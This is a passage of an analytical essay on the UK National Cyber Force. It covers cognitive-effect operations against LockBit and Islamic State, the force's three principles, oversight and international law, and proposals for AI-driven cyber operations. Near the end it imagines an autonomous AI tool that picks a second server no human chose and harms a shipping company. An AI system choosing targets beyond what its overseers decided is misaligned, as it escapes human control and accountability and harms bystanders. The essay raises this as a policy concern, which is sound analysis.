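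The claim about large groups holds up less well. Qilin had 366 victims in the third quarter of 2026, or about 122 a month. At LockBit's height, at least 2,110 victims entered negotiations with it over some 20 months, or roughly 100 a month. The two measures differ, but Qilin is clearly a large and prolific group. LockBit's level of dominance has disappeared, however, since Qilin accounts for 13% of listed victims and LockBit once accounted for a quarter of attacks.

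The wider ransomware market has become more fragmented and more active. The ten largest groups' share of victims fell from 71% in the first quarter of 2026 to 49% in the third, while the total number of victims reached a record. Palmer (2026), in *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy*, reports a separate count by Nord Security, which found 50% more attacks than a year earlier. Nord's researchers think that police action against LockBit and other groups helped to reduce attacks during 2025, but that the market has since stabilised. If they are right, police action gave potential victims a substantial but temporary benefit.

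Palmer also describes The Gentlemen, now Qilin's closest rival. Its founder seems to have run one of Qilin's best affiliate crews, fallen out with Qilin over an unpaid share, and then recruited former colleagues by offering them 90% of each ransom. Cronos was meant to create this kind of distrust between owners and affiliates. In this case the distrust arose without visible police involvement, and it led to a second group about as large as Qilin.

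This doesn't mean that Cronos failed. Gavin Webb, who led the operation for Britain, told Kello and Harknett that it stopped LockBit from becoming what "it could have been". He may be right, but the claim is very hard to test because nobody can observe how LockBit would have developed without the operation.

### Did two agencies reach the same idea separately?

Kello and Harknett add that the NCF and the National Crime Agency seem to have discovered the importance of cognitive effects independently. They suggest that the bureaucratic separation of national security from law enforcement may help to explain why neither borrowed from the other. If the discoveries were independent, Cronos would be some confirmation of the NCF's view, since two organisations with different jobs would have learned the same lesson from experience.

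But James Babbage held senior posts at both bodies. He commanded the NCF when it published the doctrine in April 2023. By June, according to the National Crime Agency's *Director General (Threats): James Babbage*, he had joined the agency to lead the national operational response to serious and organised crime. The agency announced Cronos eight months later.

This doesn't prove that he brought the idea with him. The investigation grew out of work by a regional police unit in south-west England, and Kello and Harknett trace its methods to earlier takedowns of criminal markets, such as Silk Road in 2013. Officers may have planned the psychological part before he arrived. But his move is an obvious way the doctrine could have reached the agency, and without a dated plan for Cronos there is no good reason to treat the case as independent confirmation.

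### Islamic State

British operations against Islamic State in 2016 and 2017 are closer to the NCF's work. In April 2018 a Business Insider headline repeated GCHQ's account that the agency had made it "almost impossible" for the group to operate. In a chapter of the book edited by MacColl and colleagues, Charl van der Walt and three co-authors count the operations against LockBit and Islamic State among the few publicised ones that might be examples of the doctrine.

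The Islamic State case fits the doctrine better than Cronos does, because secret interference apparently led operatives to doubt their own orders. But it is much harder to assess, because Iraqi and Syrian forces backed by coalition aircraft were driving the group out of Mosul and Raqqa in the same years. An operative might have ignored an order because it looked forged, because the commander who sent it had been killed, or because it had become impossible to carry out. To separate these causes, an outsider would have to compare the behaviour of units that received false or damaged messages with that of units that didn't, and Britain has published no data that would allow this.

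### Measuring decisions

Better measures may be possible. Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, argue that researchers on influence have relied too much on how many people a message reached or engaged, which is weak evidence of whether anyone's judgement got worse. They propose instead to measure how long the target takes to decide, how often it makes mistakes, and whether it trusts its sources too much or too little. They separate acute effects, which appear within minutes to days, from chronic effects, which build up over weeks to years and change what people find credible. Their case study is hypothetical, so the measures still need to be tested on real people.

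Researchers could test cognitive effects in a laboratory by asking two matched groups of professional hackers to break into identical networks, planting false information in one network, and comparing the groups' delays and mistakes. A clear difference would be good evidence that skilled attackers can be manipulated in this way. Defenders could use the finding directly because they control the networks that intruders enter.

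An experiment with volunteers would be less informative for the NCF, which has to interfere with systems that the adversary owns and can replace. Volunteers also have no commander to fear and no long-standing colleagues to suspect, so the experiment couldn't show whether distrust spreads through an organisation over months, as Kello and Harknett predict.

Even inside a real target's network, success could make an operation's effects harder to measure. The NCF would often have to observe the adversary through the same network it was making unreliable. If the adversary lost confidence in that network and abandoned it, the NCF would lose its view just as the operation seemed to be working.

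### The speed of war

Most of the effects that Kello and Harknett describe build up over a long period. LockBit's systems were seized after a long period of hidden access. The group had a new website within a week, and its leader was named eleven weeks after the seizure. Police can work at that pace, but a commander who needs an enemy headquarters confused on the night of an attack can't.

Kello and Harknett answer that the work should begin long before a war. A state that understands the conditions under which an adversary would risk fighting can use years of quiet interference to keep those conditions from coming together. The NCF similarly says that constant operations keep its people ready for a crisis. Emily Goldman, in the conclusion to the same book, calls British planning for layered effects "very mature" in armed conflict as well as in peacetime, though she doesn't name a British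 wartime operation that demonstrates it.

Andrew Dwyer, who warned against becoming too attuned to peacetime competition, finds it hard to imagine the force sustaining operations in a conflict while still dealing with cybercriminals. Staff who had spent years learning how to unsettle gangs might then have to switch, at short notice, to targeting an enemy army they knew less well.

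## The three principles and whether they hold the UK back

Wartime commanders need results quickly, and every check on an operation takes time. The National Cyber Force (NCF) has nevertheless committed itself to many checks, which it groups under three principles that it defined briefly in 2023.

- Accountable operations are legal and ethical, and in line with domestic law, international law and national values.
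- Precise operations rest on a deep understanding of the cyber environment, and planners design them "to be timed and targeted with precision".
- Calibrated operations are those whose impact planners have carefully assessed in its wider context, including the risk of escalation. Planners revise the assessment as conditions change.

Suppose operators want to disable a server that a foreign sabotage unit uses to direct its agents. The server is in a commercial data centre that also stores a clinic's records. Under the first principle, the operators need legal authority and a good reason. Under the second, their code must disable the unit's files without affecting the clinic's. Under the third, they must consider how the foreign government would react, and reconsider the operation if peace talks open the following week.

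The NotPetya attack of 2017 is a real example of the opposite. In a May 2022 speech, *International Law in Future Frontiers*, Suella Braverman, then attorney general (the British government's chief legal adviser), described how it hit Ukrainian banks, energy companies and government bodies. Its indiscriminate design also cost shipping, food and pharmaceutical companies around the world hundreds of millions.

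Later writers have read stricter limits into the principles than the NCF set. Van der Walt and his co-authors, in the book edited by MacColl and colleagues, take "calibrated" to mean that effects should be "reversible where possible". The NCF never promises this, and it keeps destructive operations as an option. *Responsible Cyber Operations*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, interprets precision and calibration as achieving the intended effects "and only those effects". The NCF's own standard, that risks be "proportionate to the outcome required", is looser and allows some side effects.

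### Warrants, ministers and planning

The NCF works under GCHQ's legal powers, so its operations must serve one of the purposes Parliament has given GCHQ. The main law is the Intelligence Services Act 1994. Under section 7, a secretary of state can authorise acts abroad for which someone would otherwise be liable in Britain. The NCF also needs warrants, where appropriate, under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which govern surveillance and related powers. In an armed conflict, the law of armed conflict also applies.

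The foreign secretary and the defence secretary are jointly accountable for the NCF, which responds to priorities set by the National Security Council. Three outside bodies oversee it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews how the NCF uses its statutory powers, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal is a specialist court with jurisdiction over the NCF, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee provides political oversight. The NCF calls this system "one of the strongest in the world".

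Planning has four stages:

1. Define: planners set the campaign's objectives, decide what would count as success, and list the resources and risks.
2. Develop: they refine the intelligence and the technical tools, write the operational plan, and look for ways to reduce the risks.
3. Deliver: they obtain the final authorisations and deploy the tools.
4. Impact and assessment: they measure the results, review them and report.

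An operation passes through several approvals, and the NCF says it also studies proposals it rejected. It admits that planning may take a long time but says its procedures are agile enough for fast-moving operations.

The NCF also says it designs its tools to be predictable and controllable. This may conflict with how it builds them. To save time, it prefers reusable "blocks of capability" that need as little tailoring as possible for each new target. Operators understand a reused tool better than a new one, but a tool with little tailoring may encounter something unexpected on a new network. The NCF relies on reconnaissance before and during an operation to find such surprises.

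### Who checks the checks

Dan Lomas, one of the six experts who commented for RUSI in 2023, doubted that oversight was as strong in practice. He wrote that the Intelligence and Security Committee had been quiet about the NCF, which was "another thing on the to-do list" for its members. He also asked what would happen when the defence secretary's priorities clashed with the foreign secretary's "day job". For example, a commander might want to disable a network while diplomats are negotiating with the government that owns it. The NCF says it is always clear who must approve an operation, but it doesn't explain publicly how the two ministers would settle a disagreement.

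Joe Devanny, in the same commentary, wanted more detail on how the NCF puts its principles into practice. He suggested that it celebrate specific successes, as the National Crime Agency had done with its operations against cybercrime websites. This is difficult because the NCF generally refuses to avow operations, but it could use a case to show how the principles work without naming the target. The public might learn more from reading why the NCF rejected a proposal than from another success story.

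Pia Hüsch, a RUSI researcher, and Charles Coventry, a barrister, found in their chapter for MacColl and colleagues that British officials rarely discuss the domestic law on offensive operations in public. The law also restricts what anyone may disclose about warrants. "Accountable" therefore means answerable to ministers and to a few people with access to secrets. This is real accountability, but voters have to trust those people to oversee the operations well.

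The chain of responsibility would grow longer if private companies did some of the work. Hüsch and Coventry think the most suitable way to expand Britain's capacity through industry is a tightly limited warrant combined with a detailed contract, though they know of no public example. The warrant would protect a company's staff from prosecution in Britain but not abroad. Hüsch and Coventry cite a Russian hacking suspect who was arrested in Thailand in November 2025 and faced extradition to the United States, and a British contractor on holiday could run a similar risk.

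### Sovereignty and the line between influence and coercion

How much the promise to obey international law limits the UK depends on what the law forbids, and Britain's view of that is contested. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said that sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory and affairs, does not create a separate rule against cyber operations. Braverman repeated this in 2022. In Britain's view, the main limit in peacetime is the older rule of non-intervention, which forbids states from coercing each other over matters each is entitled to decide freely.

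Unlike the UK, France and China treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break. The difference could matter if, for example, the NCF quietly degraded a criminal gang's server in a third country. The operation would not coerce any government, so on the British view it need not break international law. A government that took the French or Chinese view might say it violated the host country's sovereignty. Hüsch told RUSI that it was therefore "far from clear" what the NCF's robust framework of international law amounted to.

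Emily Goldman, the American strategist, sees the same position as a strength. In the conclusion to the collection by MacColl and colleagues, she praises Britain for upholding international law while keeping its freedom to manoeuvre, and says other states have followed its example. Both descriptions can be true, because Britain follows a legal rule but has chosen the interpretation that leaves its operators the most room.

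Braverman took a broad view of coercion, however. She said that states may gather information and try to influence one another, and that unwelcome or even hostile behaviour isn't necessarily unlawful. It becomes unlawful when it deprives a state of control over its own decisions, even if nobody can identify a particular act it was forced into. Her examples included shutting down hospital computers, cutting power to homes, disrupting a government's ability to collect taxes and altering an election count.

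Braverman was mainly thinking of attacks by countries such as Russia, but the rule binds Britain too. It has little bearing on an operation that only makes a ransomware gang distrust its software, because a gang is not a state. An operation against a foreign government is harder to judge, because the more the NCF changed that government's behaviour, the closer it would come to Braverman's definition of coercion.

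DW, the serving NCF official who contributed a chapter in a personal capacity, gives an extreme example of this. In one of DW's three imagined versions of 2035, autocratic leaders govern through "Smart City" systems that gather sensor data, surveillance and forecasts from an entire country. An intruder could distort almost everything the leaders learned about the world, until they took a path they would otherwise never have considered. Nobody would have threatened them, and they would believe the decision was their own.

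DW accepts that this could count as coercion by control, which would make it illegal under the current British position. But DW suggests that Britain should reconsider where the line falls, since Braverman herself said that customary law, which develops from what states do and say, can adapt to new technology. DW also notes that Britain already uses sanctions to push other governments to change their policies.

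The comparison with sanctions is weak. A government under sanctions knows who imposed them and can decide to endure them, whereas a deceived leadership has no such choice. Britain would also struggle to develop the law through operations it refuses to admit to, so it would have to defend the new rule openly, as DW acknowledges. Russia and China could then cite the same rule to justify deceiving British ministers.

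### The contrast with disinformation

The National Cyber Force says its "accountable, precise, calibrated and therefore proportionate operations" distinguish it from adversaries that spread disinformation on a large scale. It doesn't say its own messages are true. Some presumably are, such as the disclosure that a state is behind a particular website. But a force that sets out to sow distrust probably sometimes uses falsehoods.

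The NCF claims to differ in authority and scale. A forged message that sets six members of a terrorist cell against each other could satisfy all three principles if it had a warrant and a limited purpose. The same technique would be very hard to justify as precise if it were aimed at millions of voters, and Braverman's speech suggests it might also be unlawful if it coercively interfered with an election.

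Truth alone wouldn't separate the two sides, because a leaked email can be genuine, and Van der Walt and colleagues include hack-and-leak operations among the methods that put pressure on Western states. They also argue that adversaries are precise too, since they tailor messages to produce as much distrust and instability as possible. A more useful distinction is whether an operation targets a small group that threatens Britain or a whole population. That distinction holds only if the message stays within the group, since a forgery that a terrorist passes to a journalist can mislead the British public as well.

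### The dispute over restraint

Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos make the strongest case against the principles in their chapter for MacColl and colleagues, where they argue that in cyber warfighting, "self-limitation invites exploitation." They describe six kinds of wartime cyber campaign, ranging from attacks on military equipment to attacks on water, hospitals and food supplies, and estimate how much effort each would need in the eight phases of a war. They conclude that the winner will be the side that disrupts the enemy's whole system faster and more widely than that system can absorb.

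Their own legal assessment is a problem for this argument. They rate tightly targeted attacks on military assets as largely compatible with the law of armed conflict, but give attacks on economic systems a low rating and attacks on hospitals and water one close to zero. In the final phase of their model, all the remaining effort goes into four campaigns, including these, each at maximum intensity. Dropping the NCF's three principles would not make such attacks legal. Hüsch and Coventry note that cyber operations can amount to war crimes under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which Britain has joined, and that no British warrant could protect the people who carried them out.

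The model also isn't evidence that these campaigns would win a war, because Soesanto and Gajos assign the levels of effort by judgement, on a scale of zero to ten, and don't derive them from past conflicts. Their point about speed deserves more weight, because a lawful attack on an enemy's fuel depots could still fail if approval came a day late.

Van der Walt and colleagues concede that the principles add time and paperwork to British operations. They suspect that this pushes operators towards technical effects, because a broken server is easier to justify and measure than a change of mind. But they argue that Russia and China are constrained too. Russian operators answer to security agencies that compete for the Kremlin's favour, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps its military hackers under central command and political discipline.

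Those constraints protect the rulers rather than the people harmed by the operations. A Russian officer who needs the Kremlin's approval may have to wait for it, but doesn't have to show that a hospital will be safe. The comparison therefore shows that Britain's rivals also face bureaucracy, but not that they are as slow as Britain or have as few options. Conrad Prince, a former intelligence official, says in the same book that it is "surely a given" states with few constraints have more options.

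Van der Walt and colleagues attribute much of Britain's disadvantage to how it thinks about cyberspace. They say that Russia and China treat cyberspace as a place where people compete over beliefs and political power, while the NCF still treats it mainly as a collection of machines. If the NCF planned for the wider contest, they argue, ministers could agree on limits in advance and let operators move quickly within them. Goldman reads British practice in almost the opposite way, as combining people and technology and making cognitive effect the main objective. Van der Walt and colleagues rely partly on the few British operations that have become public, which may be a poor guide to a secret force because covert influence is the kind of work least likely to be among them.

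The proposal to agree on limits beforehand is useful whoever is right about the theory. Ministers could decide in peacetime which military networks an operator may disable during an attack, how much civilian disruption is acceptable and when to seek fresh approval. This would save time without weakening the standards. It would work less well for an unfamiliar target, because nobody could predict the side effects.

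Prince accepts the disadvantages of restraint because he thinks democracies need it to win public permission for such operations. Andrew Dwyer adds that some delay is useful because it gives officials time to reflect and to fit an operation to its purpose. He also thinks that responsible conduct helps Britain persuade undecided states, but that the NCF needs to explain the operational benefits more clearly. Outsiders can't tell how often the principles have delayed an operation or prevented a mistake.

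### "Proportionate" instead of "precise"

DW proposes keeping "responsible" but replacing "precise" with "proportionate". It draws on what writers on conventional warfare call the precision paradox. A force that invests heavily in one exact strike has to start again if it misses. In cyberspace, a defender may fix the weakness an operation relies on within hours, and months of preparation may be lost. DW would instead give operators boundaries and let AI tools look for another suitable target within them.

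Precision, however, concerns whether an operation affects the right thing, while proportionality concerns whether the harm is acceptable given the expected gain. An attack on the wrong company's server might do little damage, but it would still be a mistake. The NCF already describes its operations as proportionate, so DW's change would remove one test without adding a new one. DW insists that operations would not become indiscriminate, but that would depend on how tightly officials drew the boundaries.

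The 2023 paper doesn't mention AI. Its most relevant requirement is that tools be predictable and controllable, a standard that is hard to meet for software that chooses its own next step. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) lists unpredictability among the main risks of AI, especially in new or complex environments, and an adversary's network is usually both.

However, the same policy does not require a person to supervise every decision as it happens. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and setting the system's operating limits beforehand can be enough. DW observes that the policy discusses this in the context of defence, and the policy's example is a ship that must shoot down hypersonic missiles faster than a human could react. But the general rule is not limited to defence. DW's proposal might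 therefore be possible under existing policy if the ministry decided that the rule covered cyber tools and that the preset limits gave people enough control.

Later statements have kept the same basic position. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for all defence projects that use AI, calls for "meaningful human control" and requires a review at least every two years, so the next was due by November 2026. In a February answer to Parliament, *Defence* (2026), the minister Luke Pollard said that using AI to help select targets doesn't reduce the need for robust human judgement. His April answer, *Armed Forces* (2026), ruled out autonomous capabilities that operate without context-appropriate human involvement.

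Political pressure favours wider use. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, wrote in October that the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for military AI. A month later, Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, raised concerns about human control and criticised the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, it would be hard to check whether a system's limits had worked.

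Dwyer warns that automation could strain Britain's claim to be responsible, because calibration and precision take a lot of work. Suppose a minister authorises an AI tool to disrupt servers rented by a hostile intelligence service, but limits the harm it may do to anyone else. The first server has been patched, so the tool moves to a second one that the service shares with a shipping company. If the tool underestimates how much the company depends on that server, ships may be unable to unload. The minister approved the limits, an engineer built the tool and an operator started it, but none of them chose the second server. To keep such an operation accountable, the NCF would have to decide beforehand which of them must answer for the result, and keep a record detailed enough for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to reconstruct what the tool did.
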